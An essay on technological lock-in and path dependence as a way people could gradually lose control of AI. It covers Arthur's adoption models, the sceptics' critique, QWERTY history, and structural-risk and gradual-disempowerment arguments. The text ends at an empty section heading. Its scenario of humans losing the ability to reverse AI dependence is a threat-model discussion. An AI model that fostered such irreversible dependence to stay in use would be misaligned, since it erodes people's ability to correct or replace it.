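# Path dependence and technological lock-in as a way to lose control of AI

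## What lock-in means and why arguments about AI use it

Economists use the term "technological lock-in" when people have each chosen a technology freely and now find, as a group, that it is hard to leave. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, explained it with an imaginary island. Cars arrive there at about the same time, and no law tells drivers which side of the road to use. Nobody has a preference, so at first some keep left and some keep right. But each side becomes more attractive as more drivers choose it, since anyone on the minority side keeps meeting traffic head-on. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone else switches to it. Arthur suggests that small events, such as the timing of some traffic lights or a dog running into the road, may decide which side wins.

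Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have borrowed this idea to explain how people could gradually lose control of a technology, without assuming that the technology wants anything. Whether lock-in can explain this depends on what exactly it is. The island example introduces most of the vocabulary.

The outcome there is *path dependent*, meaning that it depends on the order of past events and not only on present costs and preferences. An observer who knew every driver's tastes still could not predict the winning side. The cause is *increasing returns to adoption*, meaning that a technology becomes more worth adopting as more people adopt it. Sometimes this happens because engineers learn from use. Arthur's example is supersonic aircraft, which improved quickly once real designs had flown. Sometimes the cause is a *network effect*, where a product is worth more to each user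 when more people use compatible products, as with telephones. Many technologies show neither. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out, and in such cases an early lead tends to shrink.

*Switching costs* are what a user must pay, relearn or give up to change from one technology to another. The economic historian Douglas Puffert uses railways to show how these costs can outlast the equipment that created them. A company that replaces worn-out wheels must buy wheels that fit the existing track, and when the track wears out, it must lay track that fits the wheels. Companies almost never replace both at once, so the width between the rails stays the same even after all the original equipment has been replaced.

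*Lock-in* is a state in which no single user gains by switching, and switching together is hard. Arthur points out that small inducements to individual drivers would probably fail. A modest bonus for driving on the left would not make up for the risk of a fatal crash. The whole island could still change sides if everyone did so on the same night, roughly as Sweden did in September 1967, when it moved from driving on the left to driving on the right.

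A technology can be locked in without being *inferior*. Arthur held only that the winner need not be the better of the two. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known sceptics, reply that what matters is *remediable inefficiency*, a worse outcome that people could replace with a feasible better one for less than they would gain. They doubt that markets let such an outcome persist, partly because a technology often has a *sponsor*, an owner who can profit by subsidising early adopters and so can rescue it from a bad start. Puffert answers that in the cases economists usually cite, people could not foresee the payoffs well enough to steer towards the better outcome. The island's choice of driving side is locked in even though nobody owns a side of the road and both sides are equally good.

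### Technology as a thing with its own will

An older explanation of how people lose control of their machines is *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates social change. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) reduced its strongest form to two hypotheses, that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all its other arrangements and that technical change is the most important single source of social change. The standard objection, which Winner reports, is that nobody can isolate the effect of technology from the effects of climate, religion, markets, politics and other causes. Societies also shape the tools they make.

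*Autonomous technology* is the related thesis that technology has escaped human direction and follows its own course. Winner conceded that the notion was, on its surface, "patently bizarre". He asked why so many level-headed people, including the physicist Werner Heisenberg and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, had reached a similar conclusion.

His best answers do not require the machine to have a will. One comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Lapps, reindeer herders in northern Finland who took up snowmobiles in the 1960s. Snowmobiles let them do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they stopped spending the winter close to their animals. The reindeer, which had been fairly tame, went wild, and after that only organised teams on snowmobiles could gather them. The herds became less fertile, perhaps because the mechanised roundups strained pregnant females.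 Families who could not afford to buy and run a snowmobile sold their stock and left herding, and a markedly equal society very quickly became stratified. The herders had chosen the snowmobile for reasons they understood, but none of them had chosen these consequences.

Winner called this *drift*. He called a second process the "technological imperative". A device works only if people also supply whatever it depends on, so a society that runs on electricity must keep building power stations. He insisted that no "occult force" was involved. He thought people who accept such commitments without discussing them are sleepwalking, and he preferred the term "somnambulism" to "determinism".

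Later scholars have divided the deterministic position more finely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), citing a 2015 article by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, separates a strong form, in which technology follows an internal logic and dictates what society does, from a weaker one, in which society also influences technology but technical momentum matters more. Dafoe complained that "determinism" had become mostly a label critics used for claims they wanted to dismiss. He treated it as a family of claims that differ on how independent technology is and how strongly it shapes society. He also thought that determinists and their opponents could both be right, at different scales of analysis. Someone who studies one invention closely will see people arguing and making choices, but those choices may matter much less across a continent over a century.

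### The complaint about slow stories

This old debate now bears on AI because of a newer kind of forecast. *Gradual disempowerment* is the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step, without a sudden coup by a machine, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Jedlička objects that such scenarios are still fundamentally deterministic. He argues that in determinism of either form, technology is "the primary locus of agency". In the scenarios he criticises, people do little except watch. Feedback only makes matters worse, and nobody organises, strikes or votes against the change.

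The objection is also political, because blaming the machine excuses its owners. Winner quotes the industrial economist Seymour Melman, who disliked talk of man as the prisoner of his weapons: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." Winner's own example of this misuse is Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the regime he had served.

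People who fear a slow loss of control over AI need to explain how humans could take all the actions themselves and still end up in a situation they cannot escape. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) supplied a category for such cases. *Structural risk* is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, and it may involve neither misuse nor malfunction. They observed that most discussion of AI sorts harms into misuse, where somebody deliberately uses a system badly, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Both categories describe the last step in the causal chain. The paper's historical example of structural risk is the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still dispute, Europe's interlocking railway timetables worked as designed but forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely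 or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war.

They propose a test in which we imagine one person behaving differently. If a more patient engineer or a less malicious user would have prevented the harm, the accident or misuse view fits. In a structural case, changing one agent leaves the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. Real cases can combine structural causes with accident or misuse. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, suspicion first fell on its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to stop, but that engineers had switched off its emergency brake for fear that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors.

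Calling a harm "structural" does not explain why the conditions that produce it persist after people notice them. Lock-in seems to be a mechanism that would explain this. For example, an imaginary insurer might hand its claims to an AI system. In the first year, its managers can easily stop using the system because the old claims staff still work there. Ten years later, those staff have left, nobody has trained replacements, and brokers have built their own software around getting an answer in four seconds. A manager who wants to stop must now rebuild a department and persuade the brokers to wait longer. People's own earlier choices have narrowed their options, and this can happen without the system having any goal, including a goal of staying in use.

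Anyone who argues from lock-in has to give up the claim that losing control of AI is inevitable. Jedlička lists path dependence and lock-in among the mechanisms that determinists overlook, because they make so much depend on particular decisions, such as the 1846 Act of Parliament that settled Britain's dispute over railway gauges. Choices about whether to release AI models openly, or what data to train them on, could be decisive in the same way. If so, several futures are possible, and a pessimist has to show why people's decisions would lead to a bad one. That is harder than extending a trend, but I think pessimists should have to do it.

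### Competition and momentum

Two other explanations also avoid assuming that technology has a will of its own, and writers on AI often conflate them with lock-in. One comes from Dafoe's 2015 article, which argued that economic and military competition can push societies along a fixed path, because those who decline a useful technology lose ground to those who adopt it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, as an example, Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would take the path to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating "at machine speed".

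The islanders, by contrast, have no rivals, and each of them is better off when the others agree. A competitor adopts a technology because of what rivals are doing now and could stop if they verifiably stopped too, whereas a locked-in user is stuck because of what everybody did before and would stay stuck even without rivals. Competition also tends to produce the same winner from any starting point, but under path dependence a chance event like the dog in the road can change the result. A treaty may therefore relieve competitive pressure, but it will not undo lock-in. The insurer, for example, would still have no claims department.

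The historian Thomas Hughes gave the other explanation, which he called *technological momentum*. He developed it in *Networks of Power*, his 1983 history of electrification, and returned to it in the essay *Technological momentum* (1994). Hughes studied whole systems, which included utility companies, banks and engineers as well as generators and cables. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarises his argument that social pressures and technical possibilities together determine a system's course. As a system grows and matures, it becomes less open to influence from society and shapes society more. Hughes did not think even a mature system was unstoppable. He called technology tamable in an interview with American Heritage, and his history describes how nervous small-town councils in Victorian England held up electrification for years.

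Momentum and lock-in overlap, since sunk investment contributes to both. But much of momentum comes from people who want the system to grow because their careers and budgets depend on it. Lock-in can occur without such people. Even if every driver on the island wished they had settled on the other side of the road, each would still keep to the side everyone else uses.

### What people are locked in to, and for how long

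The examples so far show two kinds of lock-in. *Lock-in to a version* keeps users on one of several rival forms of a technology, such as one keyboard layout or one side of the road. *Lock-in to dependence* keeps them on a technology altogether, because the means of doing without it have decayed. The Skolt herders could presumably have switched to another make of snowmobile, but they could not easily go back to skis and dogs because the reindeer were no longer tame. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg gives a larger example in *Momentum*. The car led Americans to build remote suburbs and dismantle public transport, and going back is now impractical because the dense cities that buses and trolleys once served no longer exist.

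Economists mostly argue about whether markets get locked in to the wrong version of a technology, while the worry about AI is mainly about depending on the technology at all. An office that can switch from one company's model to another's in an afternoon may still be unable to work without one. Whether markets settled on a poor keyboard therefore has little bearing on the AI argument. In 1977, Winner proposed judging technologies by how much dependency they foster, because people who rely for their existence on systems they neither understand nor control are not free to change them.

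This gives a workable meaning to "losing control". People have lost control of a collective course when they can no longer reverse it at a cost they would accept. This can happen without a machine or a small group gaining control. The loss comes in degrees and depends on who pays, since a national government may be able to afford a change that a single town cannot. It also need not be bad. Few people mind that electrification would be expensive to reverse, because few want to reverse it. They would mind if the course turned out badly, and by then reversal might cost more.

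"Lock-in" can also confuse readers because it covers very different lengths of time. Economists mostly use it for arrangements that last years or decades. The standard railway gauge, which Puffert traces back more than two hundred years to horse-drawn coal carts, is an unusually long-lived example. In AI safety the word often refers to a feature of the world, such as a political regime or a set of values, that stays fixed for centuries, millennia or longer. The philosopher William MacAskill has called this "persistent path dependence". Some of the proposed routes to it involve someone who intends the result and enforces it, such as a dictator who uses AI surveillance to make rebellion impossible. Ordinary lock-in has no such enforcer, and it can end when a new technology makes the old choice irrelevant. Anyone who expects a present dependence on AI to last for centuries therefore has to explain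 why nothing would displace it, and switching costs like those of a railway or a keyboard are not a sufficient explanation.

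## Mathematical models of competing technologies

Economists knew about increasing returns for generations but could not predict what would happen when two rival technologies both had them. In his *Principles of Economics*, Alfred Marshall considered several firms whose costs fall as they grow, and showed that the whole industry would go to "whichever firm first gets a good start". Arthur compared such a market to a pencil balanced on its point, because an economist can list the ways it might fall but cannot predict which one will happen. To address this, he put the small accidents that could decide the outcome into his model and followed them one at a time.

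Arthur's 1983 working paper took six years and 14 rewrites to reach publication, according to IIASA, the research institute near Vienna that issued it. The journal version is *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). In a later commentary, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Page counts more than 13,000 citations of the article and credits Arthur with showing that the rule that markets choose the best technology holds only under certain conditions.

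### Two kinds of buyer

Arthur imagined people replacing an outmoded machine, such as a horse-drawn buggy. Each person keeps the old one until it wears out and must then immediately buy technology A or B. Buyers know exactly what both technologies offer at that time. They choose whichever suits them better and keep it, so they don't benefit from later improvements. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win customers.

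Half the buyers, whom Arthur called R-agents, lean towards A. The other half, the S-agents, lean towards B. The working paper has letters for the payoffs, but Puffert gives figures adapted from the 1989 article. If *a* people have already bought A and *b* people have already bought B, the next buyer gets:

| | From technology A | From technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | 10 + 0.1*a* | 8 + 0.1*b* |
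| S-agent | 8 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |

At the start, R-agents take A and S-agents take B, because each group prefers its technology by 2 units. But every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff, so a lead of 20 adopters is worth 2 units and cancels the preference. Once 50 people have adopted A and 30 have adopted B, an S-agent gets 8 + 5 = 13 from A and 10 + 3 = 13 from B. If indifferent agents go with the majority, this one takes A. That pushes A's lead above 20, so everybody afterwards takes A too.

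Until one side is 20 ahead, A's lead goes up by one whenever an R-agent arrives and down by one whenever an S-agent does. Arthur imagined an observer who knows everything about the market except the order in which people's old machines will wear out. To that observer, the lead looks like a random walk, rising and falling like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. A lead of 20 for either side is an *absorbing barrier*, because a walk that reaches it never returns to the range between the two barriers.

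The observer can use the standard theory of random walks to calculate each technology's chance of winning, but cannot predict which will win. From a level start, lock-in takes an average of 20 × 20 = 400 adoptions. If A is already 10 ahead, it must gain 10 more on B to win, while B must gain 30 on A, so A's chance of winning is 30/40, or 75%. Unequal tastes shift the odds. If R-agents preferred A by 4 units instead of 2, B would need a lead of 40 to win them over, and A would win two times in three from a level start.

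Every event in these models can have a cause. Each machine, for example, wears out for some reason. Arthur defined "historical small events" as those that lie outside the observer's knowledge, so the randomness in his model reflects what the observer does not know.

Now suppose that A is 60 ahead and a government wants to save B. S-agents get 4 units more from A than from B, so a subsidy of 3 for each buyer of B changes nobody's choice. The subsidy needed also rises by 0.1 with each further sale of A. A subsidy above 8 would win over the R-agents too and give B the whole market. A subsidy between 4 and 8 makes the outcome depend on chance again. At 5, for example, S-agents return to B while R-agents stay with A, and B has a one in four chance of driving A out. Arthur wrote that a government trying to keep both technologies alive in this way puts itself on a "razor-edge". A government that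 favours one technology does better to intervene at the outset. A subsidy of just 1 from a level start, kept up until one technology wins, would give B a 75% chance.

### Why increasing returns make the difference

If every earlier adopter instead subtracted 0.1, as when demand for a popular technology raises the price of scarce materials, even R-agents would find B at least as good once A was 20 ahead, and the lead would shrink. The limits at 20 then become *reflecting barriers*, which keep either technology's lead from growing past them. After 10,000 adoptions, A's market share would therefore be within a tenth of a percentage point of one half. With constant returns there are no barriers and the lead wanders, but its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of buyers. After 10,000 adoptions it would be about 100, which moves the market share by half a percentage point.

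Arthur compared the three cases on four properties. An outcome is *efficient* if the versions people adopted never gave either kind of buyer a lower payoff than the versions they passed over. It is *flexible* if an arbitrarily small change in one technology's payoffs, at any stage, would alter how many people later choose it. It is *predictable* if the observer can forecast market share with an error that shrinks to zero. It is *ergodic* if different orders of arrival almost certainly lead to the same market share. In a non-ergodic process, early history permanently affects market share, which is the precise meaning of path dependence.

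| Returns to adoption | Always efficient? | Always flexible? | Predictable? | Ergodic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | No | No | No | No |

Arthur thought historians should therefore explain a technology's success differently depending on whether its returns diminish or increase with adoption. When returns diminish, the technology's merits explain why it won. But a technology with increasing returns may be better now because people adopted and improved it, so its present superiority does not show that it was the better choice at the start.

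Arthur found that the results also hold for more than two technologies and for unequal numbers of R-agents and S-agents, but they depend on returns continuing to rise. If the benefit of popularity stops growing after the first 15 adopters, popularity can add at most 1.5 units, less than the 2 units by which each group prefers its own technology. Nobody ever switches, and A and B share the market indefinitely. Engineers sometimes run out of things to learn from further use, so this exception could cover many real technologies.

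### Balls in an urn

The random walk suits a market with two sharply defined groups. Arthur worked with the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski on a generalised version of the Pólya urn, which suits markets where tastes vary more smoothly. In the original version, an urn contains one white ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The proportion of white balls settles at a value that can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Early draws matter most, because adding a ball can move the proportion by several percentage points when the urn holds ten balls but makes hardly any difference when it holds ten thousand.

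In Pólya's urn, the chance of adding a white ball always equals the current proportion of white balls. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, let the chance be some other function of the proportion, *f*(*x*). If *f*(*x*) is larger than *x*, the proportion tends to rise, and if it is smaller, the proportion tends to fall. The proportion can settle where *f*(*x*) = *x*, provided that small departures in either direction tend to correct themselves. Such a point is a *stable fixed point*, and the theorem is that the proportion converges to one of them. This is a version of the law of large numbers for a coin whose bias depends on past tosses instead of staying constant.

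The long-run division of a market between technologies A and B depends on how new buyers respond to the current shares. Suppose each new buyer asks three randomly chosen users which technology they have and copies the majority. If 60% of users have A, the chance that at least two of the three have it is 64.8%, so A's share tends to rise. If 40% have A, the chance is 35.2%, and its share tends to fall. An even split is an unstable fixed point, and the market ends up wholly with A or wholly with B. If each buyer instead copies one randomly chosen user, the process is Pólya's urn, and the market can settle at any division. If buyers ask three users and choose whichever technology fewer of them have, the market always approaches an even split.

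The losing technology can also survive lock-in. If one newcomer in five picks at random and the others follow the majority of three earlier adopters, the stable shares are about 85% and 15%. Either technology may become the dominant one.

The theorem identifies the possible final shares but not which of them will occur. A later paper, *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics* (Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1994), presents urn models in which the initial state affects both which final shares are possible and how likely each one is.

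### A market that picks the worse technology

In the model with R-agents and S-agents, neither technology is better for everybody. Whichever one wins, half the buyers would have preferred the other. To show that a market can settle on something worse for almost everyone, Arthur needed a second example, in which all buyers are alike. If *n* people have already bought a technology, the next buyer gets 10 + 0.1*n* from A or 4 + 0.3*n* from B:

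| Previous adopters of that technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

The first buyer compares 10 with 4 and takes A. The second compares 10.1 with 4, because nobody has bought B and so B has not improved. Every later buyer faces a wider gap and takes A too. If buyers had chosen B instead, it would have been the better technology for each newcomer after 30 adoptions. A hundred buyers receive a total of 1,495 from A, but would have received 1,885 from B. The early buyers would have received less from B than from A, though, and B's total exceeds A's only if more than 61 people buy.

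The order of arrival does not affect this result, since the buyers are interchangeable and A wins every time. The example is therefore inefficient but not path dependent, while the reverse is true of the contest between R-agents and S-agents. A model can also have both features. If B improves faster than A and buyers' tastes differ, a run of early customers who like A may prevent B from ever getting started. But evidence of one feature is not evidence of the other, and much of the later dispute came from people treating them as the same thing.

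### Three degrees of path dependence

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis complained that proponents of path dependence used plausible examples of a weak claim to win acceptance for a much stronger one. They distinguished three claims, which they called degrees of path dependence.

*First-degree* path dependence means only that an early decision has lasting effects. For example, a factory owner may choose a power system that commits the plant for decades, having taken those decades into account. *Second-degree* path dependence means that a decision turns out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. People may regret the result, and it may be expensive to change, but Liebowitz and Margolis do not call it inefficient, since no better choice was possible with the knowledge available at the time. *Third-degree* path dependence means that people end up with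 a bad outcome even though a feasible and better one was known, either when they chose or later. This kind of inefficiency is remediable, and in their view it is the only kind that conflicts with standard economics.

The same payoffs can illustrate different degrees of path dependence. If nobody knows that B will improve so quickly, the hundred buyers of A have made a second-degree mistake. If somebody knows and the buyers still choose A, the mistake may be third-degree. Arthur's table gives the payoffs but not who knows them, which Liebowitz and Margolis thought was the decisive question.

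Liebowitz and Margolis also observed, in their encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* (1998), that the example requires the two lines in the table to cross, so the technology that starts out worse must gain more from each new adopter. They thought this unlikely for network effects, because these would probably benefit rival standards about equally. A second telephone system, for instance, has no obvious reason to gain more from its thousandth subscriber than the first one did. The objection is weaker for learning, because a crude early design may well have more room for improvement than a polished one.

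### What foresight can do

Whether foresight keeps buyers from settling on the worse technology depends on how they benefit from one another's choices. With a telephone, a user's benefit depends on how many people *eventually* join. If a hundred people all buy the same technology, each ends up with 34 from B or 20 from A. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that people who know this will choose B, each expecting the others to do the same. Everyone choosing B is a *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome in which nobody gains by changing their choice alone.

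But the same is true of everybody choosing A, since a person who bought B alone would get about 4 instead of 20. Buyers therefore need to be confident about what other buyers will do, as well as knowing the payoffs. Arthur concluded in the 1989 article that rational expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in worse. He had suggested a reason in the working paper, which is that a belief about which standard will prevail can fulfil itself even if there is little evidence for it. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is stronger where the gap between the technologies is large and widely known, as with compact discs, which people bought while most music was still on vinyl.

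Arthur told Liebowitz and Margolis that he had intended a different reading of the table, in which each buyer's payoff depends only on how many people bought *earlier* and never changes afterwards. They replied that nobody would then want to go first, so sensible buyers would wait and the model could not explain how either technology got any customers. Arthur's original set-up answers this objection, because a buyer whose old machine has just broken down cannot wait. Under that assumption, even a first buyer with perfect foresight chooses A, since its payoff is 10 and B's is 4, and the benefits of starting B would all go to other people. For the first buyers to choose B, somebody would have to pass part of those benefits back to them.

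### The sponsor's sum

Liebowitz and Margolis thought that the owner of a patented technology would sell it below cost at first and recover the money from later buyers. They explained this with land. Suppose that firms gain from being near other firms, and that site B would make a better industrial town than site A once enough firms had moved there. The owner of the land at B can offer the first arrivals cheap leases and recover the money from later ones, who will pay more for a site with neighbours.

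Arthur's figures show how profitable this could be. Suppose nobody has bought either technology yet, so A is worth 10 to the next buyer. The owner of B must pay the first customer 6 to make up the difference, the second 5.7, the third 5.4 and so on. After 20 customers, B is worth 10 without a subsidy, and the owner has spent 63. The next 80 customers get more from B than the 10 they would get from an unused A, and the owner can charge them up to 948 in total for the difference. The owner could break even with the 41st customer and make a profit of 885 on the first hundred.

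Rescuing B costs more if its owner starts late. If 50 people have already bought A, A is worth 15 to the next buyer, and B's owner has to spend about 207 on the first 37 customers, more than three times as much as with an earlier start. The owner then breaks even only with the 75th customer, so the rescue would still be profitable if another hundred buyers were on the way.

A could have an owner too, who would also offer discounts. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that B's owner has more to spend, since B creates more value in the end. They assumed that payoffs rise with every ten adopters, and calculated that with a hundred adopters A's owner could profitably invest up to 1,450 and B's owner up to 2,090. On their own assumption the second figure should be 1,750, but B's owner can still outbid A's. They added that even if B had no owner, buyers might sign an agreement to adopt it, or one customer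 might be large enough to make the switch alone. A company that needed a hundred machines would do better to buy B for all of them, because it would collect the later gains itself.

This is a serious objection to Arthur's second example, which depends on his assumption that nobody owns the technologies. He recognized this, and in the working paper he considers giving pioneers a limited right to compensation from later users, much like a patent, but finds it only partly effective. Latecomers can easily get around a right that covers one narrow design, while a right over a whole technology, such as steam propulsion, would discourage others from exploring it. A sponsor also needs funding and a fair idea of how many customers will come. In the example, an owner who spends 63 but attracts only 30 buyers loses most of that money.

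### Whether remediability is the right test

Puffert accepts much of this reasoning, but his point about poor foresight applies to suppliers as well as buyers. If both expect A to stay ahead, no one sponsors B. He cites the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote that Arthur's approach applies specifically where people form their expectations from limited information.

In this example, a sponsor may find B worth supporting even with poor information about whether it will improve. If B never improves, a sponsor who has promised to support 20 customers loses 6 on each, or 120 in all. With a possible profit of 885, the gamble is worth taking if the chance of success is more than about 12%. The profit motive can therefore lead a sponsor to support B despite considerable doubt, but only if somebody sees that B might improve and can collect the profit.

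Liebowitz and Margolis would call this case second-degree and say that the market did as well as anyone could have. Puffert replies that it is still path dependent and may still be costly. He finds remediability a useful test for a government deciding whether to act, but too narrow for a historian trying to explain the outcome. The test also leaves out who wins. Two firms may compete for years over which of two equally good standards the public will adopt, and the result can make one rich and ruin the other.

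The economic historian Paul David, whose work on the QWERTY keyboard had done much to start the dispute, was less conciliatory and accused the sceptics of circular reasoning in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999). The sceptics argue that if a technology were seriously inefficient, someone could profit by replacing it and would do so, so a technology that survives cannot be seriously inefficient. David objects that this assumes markets correct their failures, which is the point in dispute. He adds that the sceptics confuse what is profitable for an individual, given the situation history has produced, with what would have been best for everyone over the whole course of events.

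David was replying in part to the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, who had asked for proof that such losses were large. He asked why the burden of proof should fall on his side. He argued that once a historian has shown that a market has strong network or learning effects, standard theory gives no reason to presume that the outcome is the best available, so those who think it is should have to show it. He is right about the theory, but that doesn't justify presuming that the outcome is inefficient. Someone who claims that a particular technology was a mistake still has to produce evidence.

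David set a more modest standard for claiming path dependence alone. A historian should find a moment when several distinct courses were open, each stable enough that people who took it would not soon drift back to the others. The historian should then show that the choice was a by-product, either because nobody was choosing for the group or because whoever did choose gave little weight to the consequences that matter now. To claim market failure, the historian must also show that the same feedback kept prices from guiding people towards the better course.

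He thought that comparing today's technology with today's alternatives also misses the money people spend along the way on patching a poor system they are stuck with. His example was the "millennium bug", the two-digit dates in old software that threatened to fail in the year 2000. He put the worldwide cost of repairs at about $300 billion. Each repair may have been sensible given the existing software, so an economist who looks only at that choice finds nothing wrong, even though earlier decisions made the repairs necessary.

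A longer reply, *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (David, 2000), argues that third-degree path dependence is close to incoherent. It describes people who stay with a technology even though they know they would all gain by switching, after counting all the money and effort needed to negotiate and carry out the switch. Rational people would already have switched, so economists who define serious lock-in this way will hardly ever find any, simply because of their definition. This criticism applies best to lock-in that persists today. Liebowitz and Margolis also count past cases where people failed to make a known and feasible improvement, and a historian could in principle find one of those.

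David also separated the reasons people get into a bad position from the reasons they cannot get out. People may get into one because those who would later benefit from a better choice do not yet exist or do not yet know they have a stake in it, and may then be stuck because too many of them would have to switch together. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other. David wanted governments to delay irreversible commitments and use the time to learn more, while weighing the drawbacks of making people wait. He denied that his analysis meant they should pick winning technologies.

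Suppose that a hundred people have bought A, that nobody could have known better, and that moving them all to B would now cost more than it is worth. Liebowitz and Margolis are right that a government should leave them alone. The other side is also right that these people are 390 units worse off than they might have been, and the next group facing a similar choice would want to know that.

### Where nobody can own the alternative

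Liebowitz and Margolis limited their optimism to markets. In the 1998 entry they accepted that many social arrangements, including religions, forms of government and slavery, did not arise from voluntary exchange. Nobody owns the alternatives to these arrangements, so no sponsor can profit by promoting them. Those who would gain from a reform may also have no way to compensate those who would lose. For example, people living under a despot cannot write an enforceable contract that pays him to leave. They wrote that bad solutions "might have considerable permanence" in such conditions.

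They were less sure about law. Judges follow precedent, which is a form of path dependence by design, and nobody gets rich by inventing a better rule, as an entrepreneur can by inventing a better product. But they cited work by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein on American states' laws for limited liability companies. Those laws tended to become uniform, yet the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard.

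This concession matters for any argument that extends lock-in beyond consumer goods, because the sceptics' case depends on someone being able to own the better option and charge for it. Nobody owns an office's habit of training its own staff, or a public body's ability to check a decision by hand, so there is no owner to subsidise either one through a difficult period.

The models also do little to explain lock-in to dependence. Arthur assumed that buyers cannot manage without a working machine and never replace the old buggy with another buggy, so they must choose A or B. A model of lock-in to dependence would have to include the decay of the old way of doing things, which Arthur left out.

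### Possibility and frequency

Researchers can use a model to prove that a series of sensible choices may lead to a bad result that is hard to leave, and to identify the conditions under which this happens. In Arthur's second example, this requires that the technology that starts out worse improves faster, that nobody can own it, and that early buyers cannot wait. Researchers can look for these conditions in a real market. Arthur wrote that whether his results apply to any part of the actual economy "remains to be empirically proven", and Liebowitz and Margolis called the theory a demonstration of possibility.

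How often lock-in occurs depends on quantities that researchers have to measure and cannot derive from the model. In the contest between R-agents and S-agents, suppose that each adopter adds 0.01 to a technology's value instead of 0.1. A technology then needs a lead of 200 adopters to lock in the market, which takes 40,000 adoptions on average. If the market had only 5,000 buyers, they would usually all have bought before lock-in occurred.

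## The historical record on the QWERTY keyboard

Economists have looked hardest for these conditions in the typewriter market. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) asked why computer keyboards still use the QWERTY layout when nothing in a computer's engineering requires it. He argued that typists, offices and manufacturers had settled on the layout in the 1890s for reasons that soon stopped mattering, and that their separate choices had kept it in place since.

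### From Milwaukee to the Universal keyboard

By David's count, Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, was the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter. He and two friends applied for a patent in October 1867. Each key on their machine swung a metal bar with a letter on its end up against the underside of the paper. If a typist struck two keys in quick succession, the bars could jam. A stuck bar then printed the same letter at every stroke, and the typist discovered this only after lifting the carriage.

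Sholes spent six years on such problems, urged on by his financial backer, James Densmore. He began with the keys in alphabetical order and rearranged them by trial and error until the layout was close to QWERTY. In March 1873, Densmore placed the manufacturing rights with the arms maker E. Remington and Sons, whose mechanics made the last changes. One change moved R into the top row, which then held every letter of TYPE WRITER, so that a salesman could type the name quickly.

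The machine cost $125 and went on sale during a depression. By 1878 the business was close to bankruptcy, and David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines when the 1880s began. Inventors were also designing typewriters without typebars. Lucien Crandall's 1879 machine had its type on a revolving sleeve. The Hammond and Blickensderfer typewriters, also without typebars, came with an "Ideal" keyboard. The ten letters on its home row, DHIATENSOR, are enough to spell over 70% of English words.

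Typewriter sales boomed in the 1880s, and manufacturers offered many keyboard layouts. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars also came to offer QWERTY, by then known as "the Universal", as an option. During the same period, engineers were removing the mechanical reason for the layout.

### Typists and their machines

David traced this convergence to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s. Its pioneers adapted it to Remington's keyboard from the start. He thought touch typing gave the industry three features that together produced lock-in.

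One was *technical interrelatedness*, meaning that the parts of a system have to fit each other. A typewriter is of little use to an office that cannot hire anyone who knows its keyboard, and typists gain little from learning a keyboard that few offices own.

QWERTY also benefited from *system scale economies*, a form of increasing returns to adoption. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY training slightly more valuable to typists. As more typists learned it, other offices had more reason to buy QWERTY machines. Employers could have broken this cycle by training their own staff on another layout, but they had little reason to pay for a skill that a typist could take to another firm.

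The third was *quasi-irreversibility of investment*. Typists who had spent months learning a keyboard could not sell the skill or easily unlearn it. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, and the new mechanisms made this cheaper still, so it paid them to adapt their machines to existing typists.

David compared the process to a Pólya urn. He thought Remington's small lead could have been enough if people expected QWERTY to win. He concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

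David could call QWERTY the wrong system only if a better one existed. August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, and W. L. Dealey had completed a new layout in 1932, which Dvorak patented in 1936. As Shipman explains, Dvorak put the vowels, which make up about 40% of typing, under the left hand and the main consonants under the right, so the hands would alternate. David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which the faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. He also quoted an Apple advertisement that promised gains of 20% to 40%.

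### The Navy's typists

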